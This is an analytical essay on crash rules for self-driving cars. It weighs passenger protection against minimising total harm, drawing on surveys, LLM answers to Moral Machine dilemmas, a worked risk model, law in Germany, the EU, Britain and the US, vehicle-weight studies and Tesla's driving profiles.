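In a 2019 letter to *Nature*, the decision researchers Barry Dewitt, Baruch Fischhoff and Nils-Eric Sahlin argued that the Moral Machine was no basis for policy. One problem is that its visitors were self-selected. About 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Reweighting the sample cannot fully correct this, because it assumes that the women who visited the site think like the women who didn't.

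Awad and colleagues acknowledge this limit but reply that their visitors resemble the people most interested in self-driving cars and most likely to adopt them early. They also found that people in countries culturally similar to the United States tended to give similar answers, which would be unlikely if people had clicked at random. Early adopters would be a good sample for a study of purchases, but these visitors answered only moral questions.

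Critics also raised philosophical objections that a larger sample would not answer. In a 2020 article called "The Immoral Machine", the bioethicist John Harris denied that popular preferences could give anyone moral permission to program cars to kill. The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques argued in 2019 that the website presented single crashes, whereas a crash rule is a policy for every car. For example, if 55% of visitors would spare the pedestrians in an otherwise even case and a manufacturer turned that preference into a rule, the pedestrians would survive every such crash and the passengers would always die, even though the majority was slight.

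Hubert Etienne, another critic, opposed using the data to automate ethical decisions, an idea some of the website's creators had explored. "A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making", a 2018 paper listed on their project page, *Moral Machine*, proposes learning people's preferences and combining them to settle new dilemmas.

In the 2018 article, Awad and colleagues write more cautiously that public preferences should not necessarily be the main authority on policy and that their data are not the final word. They argue that regulators need to know what the public thinks because people may refuse to use cars that follow ethical rules they reject. They compare their results with rules that a German government commission proposed in 2017. Those rules would prohibit any distinction by age, so regulators who followed them would have to explain to the public why a car had not given priority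 to a child.

Under another of the commission's rules, parties who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved. A self-protective car would break this rule if its passengers count as creating the risk and a bystander does not. *Goodness behind a wheel* reports that some researchers favour combining the public's intuitions with expert judgment. These two sources would probably agree that a car should not put its passengers first.

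### A representative sample in Sweden

Habla and colleagues' survey of 1,317 Swedes avoids the problem of self-selection because its sample matched the population by age, sex and education. The researchers ran it in 2017, while the Moral Machine was still collecting data. They told respondents to judge as impartial spectators and not to imagine themselves in the scene, so the survey, like the Moral Machine, measured approval.

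Respondents considered only the numbers of passengers and pedestrians, from one to five of each. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of three versions of the story, which differed in who was on the crossing.

| People on the crossing | Choices that sacrificed the passengers | Respondents who always sacrificed the passengers | Passengers needed to outweigh one pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
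| Adults crossing properly | 78% | 53% | About 4 |
| Adults crossing on red | 61% | 36% | More than 2 |
| Ten-year-old children | 89% | 66% | About 6 |

Habla and colleagues conclude that the average respondent valued passengers and pedestrians equally when all were adults and nobody was to blame. This equality applies only to each additional person. Respondents also required about three more passengers than pedestrians before they would let the car hit anyone on the crossing, so it took four passengers to outweigh one pedestrian, and adding a second pedestrian would reverse the decision.

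Some of this extra protection may reflect reluctance to swerve into people, because saving the pedestrians always meant staying on course. The Moral Machine varied these two factors separately and found that both had small effects. If the effects add together, visitors would have spared pedestrians about 58% of the time when staying on course saved them, well below the 78% in Sweden. The Swedish story had no pets, executives or criminals to distract respondents, which may have made position matter more. The self-selected sample may also have contributed to the difference.

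Only 20% of the Swedish respondents saved the greater number every time they could. Most of the others departed from that rule by protecting pedestrians, so many of them wanted a car that protected pedestrians more than a harm-minimising car would. In the version with adults crossing properly, just 8% always saved the passengers, as a self-protective car would. The survey provides no evidence that onlookers think a car should give its passengers special protection, but it doesn't show what the same people would want as owners.

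### How language models answer

Researchers have also put the dilemmas to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations and measured how far each one's nine average effects were from people's. Larger models came closer to human answers, but a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by only about 21%. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, especially among the smaller ones.

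That measure combines all nine factors, so a model can resemble people overall and still differ from them on whether to favour passengers or pedestrians. Ahmad and Takemoto's 2025 study of 52 models found large differences on this factor. Most versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o favoured pedestrians with an effect above 0.5, compared with about 0.1 for people, while several of Anthropic's Claude models favoured passengers by about 0.4. Between versions, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash went from favouring passengers by 0.7 to favouring pedestrians by the same amount.

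The instructions a model receives also affect its answers. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, told three models to answer as particular kinds of people, such as a man, a PhD holder or a conservative. Political labels changed GPT-4o's answers the most, although real conservatives and progressives had given similar answers. Almost any persona strengthened the preference for pedestrians in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

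The models in these two studies are several generations old, so their leanings are weak evidence about current systems. But if newer models vary as much, a company that let a model choose a car's crash rule could change whom the car protects just by updating the software.

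## Models of the market and the case for a legal rule

How much safety the crash rule gives a car's owner partly determines whether buyers would push the market towards self-protective cars and whether a government should intervene. This benefit has to be calculated, because surveys record only how people feel about the rule.

### A worked example

Suppose that everyone both rides and walks, and that the only dilemma that ever arises is the standard case of one passenger against ten pedestrians. Each year a person has a chance *p* of being the passenger in such a crash. Each crash involves ten pedestrians for every passenger, so the average person's chance of being one of the pedestrians is 10*p*. If *s* is the share of other people's cars that are self-protective, a person's yearly risk of dying in one of these crashes is:

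risk = (*p* if their own car minimises harm, 0 if it is self-protective) + 10*p* × *s*

The results follow the same pattern as the earlier table of a buyer's risks. Everyone's risk is *p* if all cars minimise harm and 10*p* if all are self-protective. A lone self-protective owner faces no risk, while a lone harm-minimising owner faces 11*p*. This creates a social dilemma because each owner who switches to a self-protective car lowers their own risk by *p* but adds 10*p* to the combined risk of other people.

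People face no dilemma if their chance of being one of the pedestrians is below *p*, a tenth of the average, because they are safer when all cars are self-protective.

To estimate the stakes, suppose *p* is one in ten million, people's yearly risk of dying on the road is 12 in 100,000 (roughly the American rate), and self-driving cars would cut that risk by 80%.

| Change | Effect on yearly deaths per million people |
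|---|---|
| Everyone moves from ordinary to self-driving cars | 96 fewer |
| All self-driving cars change from self-protective to harm-minimising | 0.9 fewer |

An owner who picks the selfish rule lowers their own risk by 0.1 in a million, about a thousandth of what they gain from having the safer car.

A mandatory harm-minimising rule would save 0.9 lives per million people each year, but 0.96 lives per million would be lost for every 1% of people who kept an ordinary car because of it. The rule would therefore cause more deaths than it prevented if it deterred more than about 1% of buyers. If it delayed everyone's switch to self-driving cars by a month, it would take about nine years to save as many lives as were lost during the delay.

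These results depend on guesses. A *p* of one in ten million would mean 30 such crashes a year in a country of 300 million people, which seems high, since collisions that kill ten pedestrians are rare even with human drivers. If *p* were a tenth as large, the rule would cause a net loss of life once it deterred about 0.1% of buyers. The 80% figure is also a forecast. Takaguchi and colleagues cite estimates of up to 73% for pedestrian crashes in Finland and up to 90% in the United States.

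The example also assumes that each buyer gets the whole reduction in risk, although part of anyone's danger comes from other people's driving. If buying the car brought its owner only half of that reduction, the selfish rule would be worth about a five-hundredth of that smaller reduction. The example further assumes that people who reject a harm-minimising car keep driving an ordinary one, and that without a mandate every self-driving car would be self-protective. If only half of owners would choose the self-protective rule, a mandate would save half as many lives, and losing about 0.5% of buyers would cancel the benefit.

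A buyer who weighed these risks accurately would hardly care about the crash rule. If all buyers did so, a mandate would put off almost nobody, and few people would seek out self-protective cars. People who fear that selfish cars will take over the market and people who fear that a mandate will keep drivers in ordinary cars both assume that buyers care about the rule far more than its effect on their safety warrants.

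### The argument for a mandatory setting

The best-known case for a mandatory setting comes from a 2017 article by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller. Bracanović quotes its central passages in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*. They argue that if everyone could choose a personal setting, owners willing to be sacrificed for a greater number would eventually realise that selfish owners were taking advantage of them, and would switch to the selfish setting themselves. In the end nobody would be willing to make the sacrifice, and more people would die.

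Gogoll and Müller conclude that only the government can prevent this, most simply through an industry standard that binds manufacturers. They base the standard's content on the rule they think people would agree to, which is to minimise the harm to everyone affected. They accept that it sounds odd to tell people a car that might sacrifice them is in their own interest.

In the worked example it is in their interest, since the average person's risk falls from 10*p* to *p*. The prediction that considerate owners would give up is less certain. Staying considerate raises their risk by one in ten million a year, and someone who chose the car on principle may not resent so small an increase. They would also be unlikely to notice it, because the crashes almost never happen and nobody can see how other people's cars are set.

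A virtual-reality experiment suggests that a market with personal settings might retain both self-protective and self-sacrificing cars. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, had 189 people drive along a mountain road until a group of two to seven people appeared ahead. The drivers could hit the group or steer into a chasm. Of the drivers, 39% chose the chasm in every trial, 20% always saved themselves, and 17% sacrificed themselves only once the group reached a certain size. The rest followed no consistent pattern. Even if the simulation overstates drivers' willingness to sacrifice themselves, Gogoll and Müller's argument holds only if that willingness disappears almost entirely.

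Bergmann and colleagues nevertheless want a uniform rule. They worry that manufacturers would use passenger protection as a selling point, or even sell more self-protective software to wealthier customers. Even if most owners are considerate, a rich minority could then shift risk onto pedestrians.

They also suggest a compromise, in which cars favour their passengers unless sacrificing them would clearly save more lives. A car that counted each passenger as three people would still spare the ten pedestrians in the standard case, so in the worked example it would keep the whole benefit of a mandate. It would favour its passenger only when the numbers were close, and would probably put off fewer buyers.

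### An adjustable dial

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, explored giving the passenger a dial with three positions: altruistic, impartial and egoistic. Because real crashes involve probabilities, they also described a continuous version. With the dial at *x*, the passenger's life has a weight of *x* and another person's life a weight of 1 − *x*. Much as in Goodall's scheme, the car multiplies the weight of the person each manoeuvre puts at risk by the probability that they will die, then chooses the manoeuvre with the lower result.

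Suppose the dial is at 0.6, so the passenger counts one and a half times as much as a pedestrian. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. The weighted risk is 0.30 for swerving (0.6 × 0.5) and 0.36 for staying on course (0.4 × 0.9), so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, the weighted risk of staying on course would be 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although an impartial car would still swerve. When there are several people on one side, the car multiplies that side's weighted risk by their number.

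If a passenger set the dial to value their own life at 99 times a stranger's, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to avoid a 2% risk to the passenger. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should excuse this, and say that regulators or courts would have to decide how much selfishness to allow. They would hold the manufacturer liable along with the passenger if the dial permitted an illegal setting.

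Much of their case for the dial is legal. A human driver who kills pedestrians to save their own life may be able to plead necessity, a defence for people who break the law to escape serious danger. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance faces no danger, so the defence is doubtful, and they think it would fail if the program killed many people to save one. When passengers set the dial, their own lives are at stake, so the defence may apply. The passengers could still owe compensation, and insurers would presumably charge more for a selfish setting.

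Insurance alone might solve the dilemma for owners who weigh the price of a self-protective setting against its benefit. If *p* is one in ten million and each crash kills ten people, the setting would cause one expected death per million cars each year. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, a fair surcharge would be $10 per car each year. An owner who put the same value on their own life would find the extra protection worth only $1 a year. Actual awards are often lower, but the surcharge would only have to exceed $1 to outweigh that benefit.

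On the other hand, $10 is so little that an anxious parent might readily pay it. Contissa and colleagues point out that owners could turn the dial when a child is on board. In the surveys, having a relative in the car most reliably moved people towards self-protection.

### A car without a setting

Bracanović rejects both the personal and the mandatory setting. He objects that owners who choose a selfish setting treat other people merely as a means to their own survival, without their consent. He argues that a mandatory setting does the same, except that the state chooses the victims and takes the moral decision away from individuals, and that a majority vote would not make this right.

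He adds that the fear such a practice causes can outweigh the lives it saves. He compares it to the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", an imaginary scheme in which a computer selects healthy people at random and doctors kill them for their organs. Each donor saves several patients, but everyone lives in fear of being picked.

The comparison is closer than it may seem, because the passenger in the standard case would also have lived if the car had carried on. But how much people dread a risk is an empirical question. They already accept a risk of dying on the road that is more than a thousand times as large as the risk of being sacrificed in the worked example. If they still dreaded the smaller risk, we would see fewer buyers.

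Bracanović would leave cars without any rule for choosing one life over another, but such a car still has to do something when a crash is unavoidable. People often suggest braking and staying in lane as a way to avoid the moral question, but Bergmann and colleagues observe that this is itself a moral position. In the standard case, braking and staying in lane kills the ten pedestrians, just as a self-protective car would. In the Swedish survey, where a rock lay in the road ahead, it would have killed the passengers. Which group a car with no setting favours therefore depends on the layout of the road.

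### The utility paradox

Takaguchi and colleagues use the term "utility paradox" for Bonnefon and colleagues' warning that a harm-minimising rule could lead to more deaths by putting buyers off. They propose a personal setting, at least when self-driving cars first go on sale, and argue that rival moral theories would agree on it. Utilitarians and people choosing behind a veil of ignorance would favour it because it would save the most lives, and liberals would favour it because it respects individual choice.

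The worked example partly supports this reasoning. Even if every owner picked the self-protective setting, an additional 0.9 people per million would die each year, slightly fewer than if 1% of buyers decided against the car. But the survey never measured willingness to buy a car with a choice of rules, so nobody knows whether offering the choice would attract that extra 1%.

Takaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that owners might be morally responsible, and perhaps liable, for deaths that followed from their settings, and that letting owners choose could be socially divisive. They also mention other ways to raise sales, such as subsidising cars with a particular rule, or combining rules so that a car protects its occupants when the numbers are similar and otherwise saves the most lives.

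They also suggest starting with a personal setting and imposing a harm-minimising rule once self-driving cars have largely replaced ordinary ones. Waiting would prevent the rule from driving people back to ordinary cars, since those would have left the market. But the rule may be harder to impose politically by then, because millions of owners would lose a setting they already had.

A government could reach that point sooner by banning ordinary cars. Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, argue that under plausible conditions, driving an ordinary car when self-driving ones are available would become like driving drunk. A ban on making, selling and buying new ordinary cars would then be justified, for much the same reasons as compulsory vaccination. Buyers who disliked the harm-minimising rule could keep an old car or do without, but could not buy a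 new ordinary one. Mandating the rule could therefore put off more than 1% of buyers before it increased deaths. Takaguchi and colleagues accept that their argument would not hold if a government banned ordinary cars and required self-driving ones to save the most lives.

### How much protection to allow

A regulator can choose a rule between the two extremes. In *Autonomous Vehicles: Moral Dilemmas and Adoption Incentives*, Feess and Muehlheusser (2022) use a game-theoretic model to ask how much priority for passengers a regulator should allow. They assume that self-driving cars have fewer accidents than ordinary ones, and that people favour harm-minimising cars in general but would adopt one only if it put its passengers first. In the model, the regulator therefore accepts some additional deaths in crashes to persuade more people to switch.

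The best level of passenger protection for the regulator to allow depends on how much safer self-driving cars are, how much drivers care about other people and how reluctant they are to adopt the technology. Surprisingly, making the cars safer can either raise or lower that level.

The worked example suggests why. If self-driving cars prevented 40% of deaths instead of 80%, each lost buyer would lead to half as many extra deaths, and a harm-minimising mandate could deter about 2% of buyers before it did more harm than good. The safer the cars are, the more deaths each lost buyer leads to, which is a reason to offer passengers more protection. But safer cars are also more attractive, so the regulator may not need to offer as much. This may not hold if safer cars make buyers want more protection for themselves, as Morita and Managi suspect they do.

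Several of the later surveys found no preference for the self-protective car, so the second premise looks too strong. If many real buyers would accept a harm-minimising car, the regulator faces less of a trade-off and can stay closer to the rule that saves the most lives.

### When pedestrians take advantage

Pedestrians may change their behaviour once they know how the cars will respond, which could change the number of dilemmas that all these arguments treat as fixed. *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction* (Yoo and Slavkovik, 2026) models a pedestrian who is about to cross illegally in front of a self-driving car. Each must go or stop without knowing what the other will do. If the car always stops, the pedestrian always goes, an outcome the transport researcher Adam Millard-Ball called "pedestrian supremacy".

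Yoo and Slavkovik then put two types of car on the road. One gives priority to people outside it and would sooner stop than risk a collision. The other gives priority to its occupants and keeps going. The pedestrian knows the share *q* of cars that put outsiders first but cannot tell which type is approaching. If *c* is the value to the pedestrian of crossing safely, *e* the value of waiting and *a* the value of being hit, crossing is worthwhile when:

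*q* ≥ (*e* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*)

With invented values of 1 for crossing, 0 for waiting and −9 for being hit, the threshold is 90%. If a smaller share of cars puts outsiders first, pedestrians wait and both types of car drive on. At 90% or more, this can still happen, but it is also possible that pedestrians cross, the considerate cars stop and the others keep going. Yoo and Slavkovik suggest that policymakers might keep the share of considerate cars just below 100%, so that the remaining cars deter people from stepping out.

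This is a grim form of deterrence because, in the outcome where pedestrians cross, the cars that keep going hit them. If 95% of cars were considerate, one crossing in twenty would end in a collision.

The self-protective type in this model is also harsher than the one in the surveys. It risks a minor collision to avoid the delay of stopping, so it puts its passengers' time ahead of a pedestrian's safety. Someone who wants a car that would save their life instead of a stranger's may still want it to brake for people who cross without looking. The model is therefore better evidence about how readily cars should give way than about crash rules.

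The market may also favour less considerate cars because passengers lose time every day in a car that gives way to everyone. Yoo and Slavkovik note that buyers may find such a submissive car less appealing. This daily annoyance could affect sales more than a one-in-ten-million risk of death.

### What the law requires

Bergmann and colleagues cite the view of the German government's ethics commission, which reported in 2017, that expecting people to sacrifice themselves in an unavoidable dilemma would be incompatible with human dignity. The commission also ruled out sacrificing uninvolved people. It thought that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but it refused to allow one life to be weighed against another.

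The commission's members disagreed about the reasons. One passage of the report resembles the veil of ignorance argument: if a program lowers the risk to every road user equally, even the people it later sacrifices had an interest in it beforehand. The commission concluded that genuine dilemmas depend on the situation and that no standard program could resolve them in an ethically unquestionable way.

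Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021 adopted only part of this. It requires a self-driving car to have a system that avoids and reduces harm and puts human life above other interests. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. The Act neither bans setting lives off against each other nor requires the car to save the greater number.

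A decree of June 2022 went further, in response to a Mercedes representative's statement that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. Under the decree, a car that can protect its occupants only by endangering other people's lives must not treat protecting those people as less important than protecting its occupants.

In a 2020 report, an expert group advising the European Commission, chaired by Bonnefon, doubted that anyone could regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. The group instead recommended looking at how cars distribute risk in all their driving, and reducing the extra danger that pedestrians and cyclists face. Regulators would then judge a car by its record over many journeys rather than by what it does in a single dilemma.

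The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain a crash rule much like Germany's. The software must not value lives differently by age, gender or other personal attributes, or favour the lives of people inside the vehicle over those of people outside (Comenius Blog, *Top priority*, 2024). The European Commission (2026) amended other parts of the regulation in March, adding an annex of specifications for approval authorities to assess.

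Under these rules, a manufacturer may not sell a fully automated car that is self-protective, and the dial's egoistic setting would also be illegal. The rules do not require a car to minimise harm. A car that chose at random between its passenger and ten pedestrians would arguably comply, since it would prioritise neither. But the third step of the wider argument fails for the vehicles the rules cover, because sellers may not supply self-protective cars however much buyers want them.

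The case for a legal rule depends on whether it can be enforced. If driving software has learned from examples, its priorities aren't written in any line of code, and an inspector would have to infer them from many simulated crashes. Germany has had little practice with enforcement so far. The move from trials to regular service has been stalling, according to *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a paper from Bitkom, the country's digital industry association.

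Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains no crash rule. It requires the government to publish safety principles meant to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make the roads safer overall. The government scheduled the full system for the second half of 2027. A car could be safer overall by protecting its passengers very well and pedestrians no better than drivers do now, so the protection of people outside the car depends largely on what the principles say about them.

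The United States leaves the crash rule to manufacturers. In their 2016 guidance, federal regulators asked companies to address ethical conflicts, such as between the safety of a car's occupants and that of other people. They dropped the subject when they replaced the guidance in 2017, and the federal safety standards do not specify whom a car should protect. Lawsuits and public anger could still deter an American manufacturer from selling a self-protective car.

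## What buyers and operators of real vehicles have chosen

No manufacturer appears to have sold a car that lets the buyer choose between a crash rule that minimises total harm and one that protects the occupants. There is therefore no direct market evidence for the second step of the wider argument, that people facing a real choice would take the self-protective machine. The closest substitutes are purchases of ordinary vehicles that protect their occupants and endanger other people, and companies' decisions about how their automated cars drive.

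### Heavy vehicles

When a heavy vehicle hits a lighter one, people in the heavy vehicle are more likely to survive and people in the lighter one are more likely to die. Economists call the added danger to people in the lighter vehicle an external cost, because the buyer of the heavy vehicle does not bear it. Several economists have studied "light trucks", an American category that covers pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles (SUVs).

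White (2004), in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, estimated that for every million light trucks that replaced cars, 34 to 93 more car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died each year. For each fatal crash that people in large vehicles avoided, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving others occurred.

An earlier working paper, White (2002), explains the method. White used a sample of crashes that American police reported between 1995 and 1999 to estimate how the chance of a death depended on the types of vehicle involved, controlling for speed, darkness, weather, seatbelt use and the drivers' ages. White then calculated how the yearly number of fatal crashes would change if cars replaced every SUV, or every pickup and van.

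| People who die in the crash | Cars replace all SUVs | Cars replace all pickups and vans |
|---|---|---|
| Occupants of lighter vehicles | 202 fewer | 1,470 fewer |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 594 fewer | 2,225 fewer |
| People who switched to cars | 1,819 more | 1,435 more |

On these figures, pickups and vans cause 2.6 fatal crashes for other people for each one they prevent among their own occupants, while SUVs prevent more fatal crashes than they cause. The SUV result looks like an arithmetic error. White multiplied by 4,167,000 crashes a year involving SUVs, but a footnote in the same paper gives 580,000. With the smaller number, the increase among people who switched would be about 230, and SUVs would cause roughly 3.5 fatal crashes for each one they prevented, which is much closer to the published ratio of 4.3.

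The pedestrian figures are also rough, and the effect for SUVs was not statistically significant. But Lefler and Gabler studied American crashes in the 1990s and found that pedestrians were two to three times as likely to die when a light truck hit them as when a car did.

Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds That Kill*, measured weight directly using police reports from eight states, which often record a number that identifies each vehicle's exact model. Being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the risk of death by 40% to 50%. According to NBER's research summary, *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*, the chance of a death is 0.19% per collision, so the extra weight adds about one fatal collision per 1,100 collisions.

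Three checks in the working paper by Anderson and Auffhammer (2011) suggest that the effect of vehicle weight on deaths is not simply due to reckless drivers preferring heavy vehicles. Deaths did not rise with weight when two equally heavy vehicles collided, as they should have if drivers of heavy vehicles tended to have worse crashes. The effect also persisted after the researchers allowed for differences between makes and models, and when they considered only the extra weight from carrying more people.

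Whether heavy vehicles create a social dilemma depends on what happens once everyone has one. White gives an invented example where a crash costs $10 between two heavy vehicles, $15 between two light ones and $25 between one of each. As heavy vehicles replace light ones, the total cost of crashes rises until 40% of the fleet is heavy, then falls to a third below where it started. Early buyers in this example harm other people, but everyone is better off once all vehicles are heavy.

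Anderson and Auffhammer report in ACCESS Magazine that collisions between two heavy vehicles were no safer on average than collisions between two light ones. The protection a driver gained from extra weight was about equal to the protection other people lost. They compare the result to an arms race, in which each side pays for more weapons and neither becomes safer. For drivers, this is a social dilemma whose main cost is the money spent on larger vehicles and fuel. Pedestrians cannot protect themselves by adding weight, so they only become less safe.

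### Why people buy heavy vehicles

People buy large vehicles for space and status as well as protection. White writes that families see large vehicles as safer for themselves, but does not measure how much this belief affects what they buy.

Li (2012), in *Traffic safety and vehicle choice*, came closer by building safety into a model of demand for new vehicles. The model used American sales from 1999 to 2006, when light trucks' share of the market approached half. Li estimated that over its lifetime a light truck imposes $2,444 more in accident costs on other people than a car does. Li could then use the model to predict what buyers would do if they had to pay that amount in tax.

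Li reports in Resources, an environmental economics magazine, that the tax would have reduced sales of new light trucks by 12.3% in 2006 and raised sales of new cars by 8.8%. It would have prevented the equivalent of 204 deaths, counting 20 incapacitating injuries as one death. Li attributes about 14% of light trucks' market share to the arms race.

This suggests that most of the demand for light trucks would remain if buyers paid for the danger to others. Li's estimate measures how much of the market depends on buyers not paying for that harm, not how much they value their own safety. Someone who badly wanted protection would pay the tax, so the estimate doesn't show that only 14% of buyers wanted protection or that the other 86% bought their vehicles for space or status.

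Fuel prices and regulation have also changed what people drive. According to Anderson and Auffhammer, the average new vehicle in the United States weighed 4,060 pounds in 1975 and 3,228 in 1980, after petrol became more expensive and the government introduced fuel-economy standards. Petrol prices then fell, and by 2005 the average weight had returned to its 1975 level. Li adds that light trucks faced looser rules on fuel economy and body design than cars did, largely because of lobbying by manufacturers. If buyers had valued protection above everything else, they would probably not have given up 800 pounds of protective weight within five years, although the standards also limited what manufacturers could sell.

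Some of the protection may also be imaginary. Li cites research by Ted Gayer, who found that when a light truck and a car collided, the truck's driver was 0.3 to 0.7 times as likely to die as the car's driver. But light trucks crashed more often, which cancelled out the advantage. Buyers who wanted safety may have felt safer without being safer. A manufacturer of self-protective cars could sell the same feeling, since hardly any owner would ever learn whether the crash rule worked.

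The main weakness of the purchases as evidence about crash rules is that buyers may not be thinking about the danger to others. In the 2016 surveys, respondents read that a car would kill ten people to save them. Nobody tells pickup buyers anything similar, and Anderson and Auffhammer think buyers often ignore the danger to others. The sales therefore show that many people will accept a product that shifts risk onto strangers when nobody draws attention to that risk, but not that they would choose it knowingly. Sellers of self-protective cars would have every reason not to mention the danger to pedestrians.

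### Why insurance has not corrected the problem

The legal treatment of heavy vehicles suggests that insurers might not charge more for a selfish crash setting. White explains that American courts generally hold drivers liable only if they were negligent, and apply the same standard of care whatever the vehicle. A careful driver in a heavy truck owes nothing for the additional damage its weight causes. In states with no-fault insurance, each insurer pays for its own customer's injuries, so the driver of the lighter car bears more of the cost.

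Even negligent drivers rarely pay in full for the harm they cause. Anderson and Auffhammer note that the US Department of Transportation valued a life at $5.8 million in 2008, while the minimum liability cover in 44 states was $25,000 or less per injured person. Few families could pay the difference. Under similar rules, the owner of a self-protective car would pay almost nothing for the risk to pedestrians and would never face the surcharge in the earlier worked example.

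### Bull bars

Bull bars are metal bars that drivers fit to the front of a vehicle, originally to protect it in collisions with animals. A rigid bar also concentrates the force of an impact on a pedestrian. In 2005 the European Union adopted a directive requiring the bars to pass tests of how badly they would injure a pedestrian, which in effect kept the most rigid designs off new vehicles.

A 2019 article for engineers by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan mentions both the bull bar and the trolley problem in its title. The two cases are more alike than they seem. A driver who fits a bull bar does not pick a victim, and it may be impossible to tell whether the bar made the difference in any one crash, but over thousands of crashes more pedestrians die. European regulators could act on that pattern without deciding what should happen in any single collision.

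The case gives some support to the third step of the argument, because manufacturers supplied bull bars, which endangered pedestrians, until the law restricted them. But many drivers never wanted one, and vehicles without them stayed on the market.

### Mercedes and the person in the car

In October 2016, a Mercedes manager appeared to announce that the company's self-driving cars would be self-protective. "Save the one in the car," Christoph von Hugo, who was responsible for driver assistance and active safety, told *Car and Driver* at the Paris motor show, as quoted in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*. Fortune (2016) connected the remark with the surveys published in *Science* that year and reasoned that the policy would make the cars more attractive to buyers.

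Von Hugo's reasoning was narrower than the headlines suggested, because he was describing a case in which only one death can be prevented with certainty. A car can predict what braking will do for its own passengers better than it can predict where a pedestrian will be after it swerves. Someone who wanted to minimise expected deaths could agree with him about the tunnel, where one life is at stake on each side. With ten pedestrians ahead, the same person would let the car protect its passenger only if the chance of saving the pedestrians was very low.

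About a week later, Daimler, which owned Mercedes, issued a correction saying that the magazine had misquoted its manager and that the company had made no decision in favour of occupants. It said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives, and that choosing one person over another would be illegal in Germany. Daimler said it would follow the law and do what society considered acceptable.

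If firms expected to profit from advertising self-protection, Daimler passed up a good opportunity. Joshua Greene had predicted that the public would condemn manufacturers whether their cars put passengers first or sacrificed them to save others. Jalopnik similarly argued that a luxury brand would look monstrous if its cars ran down pedestrians to save wealthy owners, but that few people would buy a car that might sacrifice them, so the safest course was to avoid the question.

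That silence creates a problem for the third step. Buyers can drive considerate cars out of the market only if they know which cars are considerate, and they can't know that if every manufacturer refuses to discuss its crash rule. A company might still build a car that favours its passengers, for instance because they are the most likely to sue, but consumer preference would have little to do with that decision.

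### Driving profiles in Tesla cars

Tesla owners can choose how their car drives, but not whom it would protect in a crash. Tesla's Full Self-Driving system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a human driver has to supervise it. The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* section of the Model S owner's manual lists five speed profiles. The default, Sloth, stays below the speed limit. Chill keeps to slower lanes, Standard follows the flow of traffic, Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max is faster still.

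Tesla first tested a driver assistance mode called Mad Max in 2018 and removed it after a public outcry, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*. It released the mode to customers in 2025. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), then asked Tesla for information about it, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). The agency was already investigating 2.9 million Teslas over 58 reports of traffic violations, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

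Reuters later interviewed Tesla employees who label video from customers' cars. According to a summary in TechYes' *Tesla isn’t close to safely delivering self-driving vehicles at scale* (2026), one described cars regularly exceeding speed limits by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced Mad Max, and another reported a car travelling at 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. These accounts show that the behaviour occurs, but not how common it is. Tesla does not appear to have published how many drivers use each profile, so nobody outside the company can tell how popular Mad Max is.

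Tesla's driving profiles are the closest thing on sale to a personal setting, and Tesla offered a selfish one despite the earlier outcry. But drivers who choose Mad Max, the fast profile, do so to save time, and they accept more danger for themselves as well as imposing it on other people. That is almost the opposite of seeking protection. A preference for Mad Max would therefore show limited concern for strangers, but not demand for a self-protective car.

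Some owners want more restraint than Tesla offers. Earlier versions of the system let drivers set a maximum speed, but Tesla replaced that control with the profiles in 2025. IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes complaints that Standard drives too fast and that Mad Max sometimes drives below the limit. The profiles can behave quite differently from one software update to the next. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, indicated in August 2026 that the old control would not return.

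Drivers have reason to care, because they remain responsible for any speeding ticket the car gets. In the Korean choice experiment, too, legal responsibility affected people's choices more than whether the car protected the driver or the pedestrian. The dispute also shows that owners may have little control over a machine that acts for them, even if they can choose its profile, because the company decides what each profile does.

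Other suppliers could offer a similar range. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, chief technology officer of the driving-software company Mobileye, told the *Wall Street Journal* that its software could make a sports car drive aggressively and a minivan put safety first. The same article, *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024), reports that Volvo planned to have its autonomous cars drive calmly and within speed limits. If both companies followed these plans, buyers could choose between considerate and aggressive driving, much as they now choose between family cars and sports cars.

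### Robotaxis and the operator's choice

In a robotaxi, a self-driving car that carries paying passengers, the rider chooses the destination, but the company that runs the fleet chooses how the car drives. The rider's safety depends on software the rider did not select, and the rider has no setting for how it should act in a crash.
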